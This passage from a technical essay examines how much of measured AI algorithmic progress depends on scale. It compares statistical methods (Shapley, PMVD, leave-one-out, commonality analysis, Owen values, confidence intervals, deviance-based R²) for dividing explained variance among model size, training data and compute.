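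Patel and Han doubt that the result holds for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They add that many model innovations are valuable because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

### How far small experiments extend

The same worry applies more strongly to the 3,360-fold figure. Anson Ho, reviewing the work for Epoch AI, points out that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. The rate at which the transformer's advantage grows might change between those scales. He still thinks the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to the idea that scale-dependent gains explain much of the measured progress.

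Gundlach and colleagues find that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the progress throughout that range, so the ranking is less sensitive to this change than the total is. But every version assumes that the curves stay straight on a log scale. The Chinchilla formula gives reason to doubt this, since *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target widens.

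The LSTM curve is another weak point, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but almost none have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at each size might improve the LSTM's scaling, which would shrink the largest item in their table.

If other doubts about the study are right, the part that depends on scale is larger. The study counts mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rises with compute. A commenter on the forum version of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the study, explains that a careful comparison could miss this because a sparse model needs several times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one to get the most from its compute.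 An experiment that changes only the architecture and keeps the dense model's ratio of tokens to parameters therefore puts the sparse model at a disadvantage.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a larger model of about 165 million parameters. Three innovations that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, compared with literature estimates of 10- to 50-fold or more for innovations that need a lot of compute. One of the three was FlashAttention, which speeds up training without changing the number of operations, so the Gundlach study's measure would show no gain from it. Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford frontier runs, which suggests that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment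 at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. The final runs for the Gundlach study took three days on eight older chips.

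## Simulations and rival measures

Training experiments show how models respond to size and data, but researchers use simulated datasets to test how well a statistical method recovers the shares. They set the true coefficients in the simulation, so they know the correct shares.

Grömping ran simulations of this kind with four factors to compare Shapley shares with proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), an alternative by Barry Feldman. Both average a factor's contributions over all orderings, but PMVD gives some orderings more weight than others. She used correlations from −0.9 to 0.9, seven sets of coefficients, samples of 100 or 1,000 observations, and a true R² of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9, and repeated each combination 500 times.

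### Stable is not the same as meaningful

When the factors were positively correlated, as size and data usually are, Shapley shares varied clearly less from sample to sample than PMVD shares. PMVD shares varied slightly less than Shapley shares at moderate negative correlations, and very little for factors with a true coefficient of zero. Because PMVD's disadvantages were larger than its mostly small advantages, Grömping prefers Shapley shares on this criterion.

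The running example, with coefficients of 0.6 on size and 0.2 on data and a correlation of 0.9, shows where the stability comes from. In 95% of samples, the estimate of size's share would fall in roughly these ranges:

| Measure | True value | 100 models | 800 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 55% | 48% to 61% | 53% to 57% |
| PMVD share | 90% | 33% to 100% | 74% to 98% |

Both rows reflect the same uncertainty about the coefficients. With 100 models, the estimated effect of data could be anything from slightly negative to 1.4 times the effect of size. The Shapley share varies little despite this uncertainty, because at a correlation of 0.9 it is close to 50% for almost any positive coefficients. This low variability is useful only if the share measures something the analyst wants to know, since a constant value of 50% would vary even less.

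### Leave-one-out and commonality analysis

The rival measures differ mainly in what they do with the 0.540 of explained variance that either size or data can account for.

| Measure | Size | Data | Sum | Size's part of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.616 | 55% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 90% |
| PMVD | 0.554 | 0.062 | 0.616 | 90% |
| Decorrelated importance | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.400 | 90% |

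Leave-one-out is the fall in R² when the analyst drops a factor from the full regression. It excludes the overlap, so the two values add up to only 12% of the explained variance. Grömping notes that it ranks factors in the same order as their t-values (a t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error), so analysts can get the ranking from the output of any regression program.

Correlation can make an influential factor look unimportant on this measure, so Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing each value by the part of the factor's variance that the other factors can't predict. Here that part is 0.19 for both factors, and dividing by it gives the squared coefficients, 0.36 and 0.04.

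They also suggest dropping a factor together with the factors most correlated with it, in steadily larger groups. In the three-factor example with release date, dropping size lowers R² by 0.080, dropping size and data lowers it by 0.320, and dropping all three lowers it by 0.657. The increase from 0.080 to 0.320 shows the extent to which data substituted for size when only size was dropped.

Commonality analysis reports the overlap, 0.540 in the two-factor example, as a separate item. With three factors there are seven parts:

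| Part | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Size only | 0.080 |
| Data only | 0.000 |
| Date only | 0.041 |
| Size and data | 0.240 |
| Size and date | −0.012 |
| Data and date | 0.008 |
| All three | 0.300 |

Splitting each part equally among the factors it involves gives the Shapley values. The value for size is 0.080 + 0.120 − 0.006 + 0.100 = 0.294. The table is therefore enough to compute the Shapley values, and it also shows how much of each one comes from dividing shared parts equally.

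The negative entry is hard to interpret, since variance can't be negative. The number of parts also grows quickly, to 1,023 for ten factors. Grömping sees limited use in so much detail about an inherently crude analysis, and would rather work on a better model of the causes. That seems right for ten factors, but for two or three the table is short and gives more information than the average.

### PMVD and the exclusion property

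Feldman objected that a factor with a coefficient of zero in the full regression can still get a positive Shapley share. He wanted such a factor to get a share of zero, a requirement known as exclusion, and chose the PMVD weights to guarantee it.

An ordering gets a large weight if little remains for its later factors to explain. With two factors, the weight is inversely proportional to what the second factor adds. Data adds 0.008 after size, and size adds 0.068 after data, so the ordering that starts with size gets nine times the weight of the other, or 90%. Size's contribution is then

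0.9 × 0.608 + 0.1 × 0.068 = 0.554

With two factors, the PMVD shares are always proportional to the squared standardised coefficients, whatever the correlation. That is why the last three rows of the comparison above agree on 90%. With more factors they can disagree. In the three-factor example, data's coefficient is exactly zero:

| Measure | Size | Data | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 45% | 34% | 21% |
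| Leave-one-out | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| PMVD | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Decorrelated importance | 87% | 0% | 13% |

Huettner and Sunder point out that PMVD violates monotonicity, the condition that a factor's contribution can't fall if the factor adds at least as much to every subset as before. Suppose that in a second set of models size again explains 0.608 alone and adds 0.068 after data, but data now also explains 0.608 alone and adds 0.068 after size. The amounts size explains haven't changed, but its PMVD contribution falls from 0.554 to 0.338. Its Shapley contribution is 0.338 in both sets.

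A US patent also restricted use of the method. When Grömping wrote her 2015 review, her software offered the method only to users outside the United States.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends exclusion beyond linear regression. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, the input with a coefficient of 0.001, which had a Shapley value of 0.2028, gets 0.0000005 under the proportional method. Because an irrelevant factor's estimated contribution is almost never exactly zero in noisy data, the paper first screens out factors that don't seem to improve predictions, then divides the variance among the rest. Screening alone wouldn't be enough for Shapley values, because a weak factor that survives it can still get a large share through its correlation with a strong one.

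The choice of method may affect the factors' rankings less than their percentage shares. Grömping finds that Shapley and PMVD shares often rank the factors in the same order, and suggests calculating both.

### Decorrelated importance and missing models

Verdinelli and Wasserman define the decorrelated importance of model size as how much accuracy predictions would lose without size if size and data were independent but scores still depended on them as they do now. In a linear regression, this equals the factor's squared coefficient times its variance.

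The measure depends on how models with unusually large size relative to their training data would score, and developers have trained hardly any. If size and data were independent and normally distributed on the log scale, about 8% of models would be at least two standard deviations further above average in size than in data. At a correlation of 0.9, only about four in a million would be. The linear formula makes this problem easy to miss, because a linear regression fills in the missing scores by extending a straight line, which may be wrong.

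The problem becomes visible with more flexible methods. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, with 1,000 observations, one factor was roughly three times the square of another, so large regions had no data. The decorrelated estimate was much too low. They call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it removes one distortion and introduces another, and they recommend the rescaled leave-one-out measure instead. The grids of training runs in the previous section are a better solution because they include the lopsided models, though only at small scale.

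### Grouping and the Owen value

Analysts often have factors that belong together, such as a set of developer labels or several measures of scale. The Owen value generalises the Shapley value to this case by averaging only over orderings in which each group's members enter consecutively. A group's total then equals the Shapley value the group would have as a single factor. Mertens and colleagues in effect used such totals when they entered the periods as one group and the developers as another.

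In the example with redundant compute, grouping size and compute into a single factor raises their combined share. When size and data are uncorrelated, the separate Shapley values are 0.193 for size and 0.173 for compute, which sum to 0.367 before rounding. The grouped factor explains 0.400 if it enters first and 0.360 if it enters after data, for an average of 0.380. The totals differ because grouping rules out the two of the six orderings in which data enters between size and compute.

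| Grouping | Size | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 (48%) | 0.033 (8%) | 0.173 (43%) |
| Size with compute | 0.200 (50%) | 0.020 (5%) | 0.180 (45%) |
| Size with data | 0.200 (50%) | 0.040 (10%) | 0.160 (40%) |
| Data with compute | 0.180 (45%) | 0.040 (10%) | 0.180 (45%) |

Data's share ranges from 5% to 10% depending on which pair the analyst groups, even though the regressions behind the table are the same. Analysts therefore need to state the grouping when they publish a share. Huettner and Sunder assume that the analyst knows the groups in advance, but there is a case for each pairing of size, data and compute.

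### When the causal order is known

Whether the exclusion rule is reasonable depends on how the factors affect one another, as Grömping's two causal models illustrate. A share of zero for compute is sensible if compute follows from the choice of size and data, but would be wrong if a developer sets a compute budget first and then divides it between the two. The rule can't be used to tell which case applies, because compute has no definite coefficient when it is exactly 6ND.

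An analyst who knows the causal order can use it in place of the average over all orderings. Grömping treats this as a weighted average in which one ordering has a weight of one and the others have zero. For AI training the order is only partial, because neither account says whether size or data comes first. The natural solution is to average over just the orderings that fit the account:

| Orderings used | Correlation of size and data | Size | Data | Compute |
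|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Compute first | 0.9 | under 1% | under 1% | 99% |
| Compute last | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Compute last | 0.9 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| All six | 0 | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| All six | 0.9 | 35% | 30% | 35% |

(Size and data get equal shares when compute comes first because, once compute is known, either of them supplies all the remaining information. It doesn't mean that they have equal effects.)

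The shares depend far more on the causal account than on the choice of grouping, so evidence about how a developer works is more useful here than a better formula. DeepMind fixed compute budgets in its Chinchilla experiments and looked for the best way to divide them between model size and training data, which fits the first account. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, which looks more like the second. A pool of models from many developers probably mixes the two, in which case no single order is right for the whole sample.

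Huettner and Sunder mention a version of the theory that builds in a known causal structure by restricting which combinations of factors can occur. Grömping thinks that anyone who can specify the causal structure in detail should fit a model that represents it instead of using importance measures.

### Confidence intervals for Shapley shares

Most published intervals for Shapley shares come from the bootstrap. The analyst resamples the data many times with replacement, recalculates the shares each time and reports the range covering the middle 95% of the results. These intervals can be too narrow. Grömping reports that in some of her simulations they did not contain the true value up to about twice as often as they should, which for a 95% interval would mean about 10% of the time.

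Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, use a formula instead of resampling to get a standard error for each share. The formula starts from the known sampling errors of correlations. These errors carry through to the shares because the correlations determine the R² of every subset of factors, and the Shapley values are weighted sums of differences between those R² values. The same calculation can be used to test whether two shares differ.

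They tested the formula on simulated samples with three factors and 5 to 2,000 observations. With at least 10 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value more than 85% of the time in every setting. They recommend the formula for samples of up to about 50 observations and when computing time matters. The bootstrap did better for some larger samples.

In two of the three sets of simulations, bootstrap intervals for factors unrelated to the outcome never contained the true value, zero. Because chance always raises R² a little, every resampled share is above zero, and so is the whole interval. A bootstrap interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence that a factor such as developer labels matters.

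Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, divide a different R², which measures how well the regression predicts observations it wasn't fitted to. This reduces the credit for chance fit, since an irrelevant factor tends to make such predictions worse, but it also means that a share can be negative. Their program also speeds up the calculation, which makes it practical to sample many more orderings when there are too many factors to try every ordering.

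Confidence intervals are hard to construct with any method when the true importance is close to zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that an estimate's sampling distribution changes shape as importance approaches zero. They know of no interval that is both reliable there and as short as possible, so they widen theirs.

Confidence intervals that are valid for flexible prediction methods with dependent factors are very recent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives them for a measure that accounts for dependence between the factors. With 500 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulated samples. However, the factors in that test were independent, so it doesn't show how the intervals perform at a correlation of 0.9.

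These tests all treat observations as independent, but leaderboard entries often aren't, because many share a base model. An analyst who resamples single entries will get intervals that are too narrow. Resampling whole base models, or whole developers, would be safer.

### Scores as proportions

Converting benchmark scores to log-odds before a linear regression works poorly at the extremes, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the probability of a correct answer directly. It is a type of generalised linear model, a class that also covers counts and other outcomes that don't suit ordinary regression.

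Least squares no longer applies, so the analyst needs another measure of fit to divide. Acemoglu and colleagues propose one based on deviance, which measures how much less probable the observed results are under the regression than under a model that reproduces every observation exactly:

R² (Kullback–Leibler) = 1 − deviance of the regression / deviance of a model with only an average

The fraction of deviance explained is zero without any factors, never falls when a factor is added, and reaches 1 for a perfect fit. The Shapley values are therefore never negative and add up to the fraction explained by the full regression. In a linear regression, this fraction equals the ordinary R².

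McFadden's R², a popular alternative, agrees with the proposed measure only when every outcome is 0 or 1. In the paper's regression of doctor visits, which are counts, the proposed measure gives 22.1% and McFadden's gives 15.6%. Each factor's percentage of the explained part is the same under both, but McFadden's figure can't reach 100%, so it understates how well the regression fits.

For benchmarks, the result also depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose one model answers 30% of the questions correctly and another 90%, and a regression predicts both scores exactly. If each model's score is one observation, the regression explains 100% of the deviance. If each answer is one observation, it explains only about 30%, because it doesn't predict which questions a model will get right. Each factor's share of the explained deviance is the same in both cases.

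Logistic regression assumes that models with the same size and data differ only by luck on individual questions. Real models differ by much more, so its usual standard errors will be far too small on a benchmark with thousands of questions. The order in which factors enter the regression can also matter, even when they are uncorrelated. For example, a dataset might have four equally common kinds of model, combining small or large size with little or much data. If the log-odds of a correct answer are −1 for small models with little data, and larger size and more data each add 1.5, then size accounts for 47% of the explained deviance when it enters first and 53% when it enters last.
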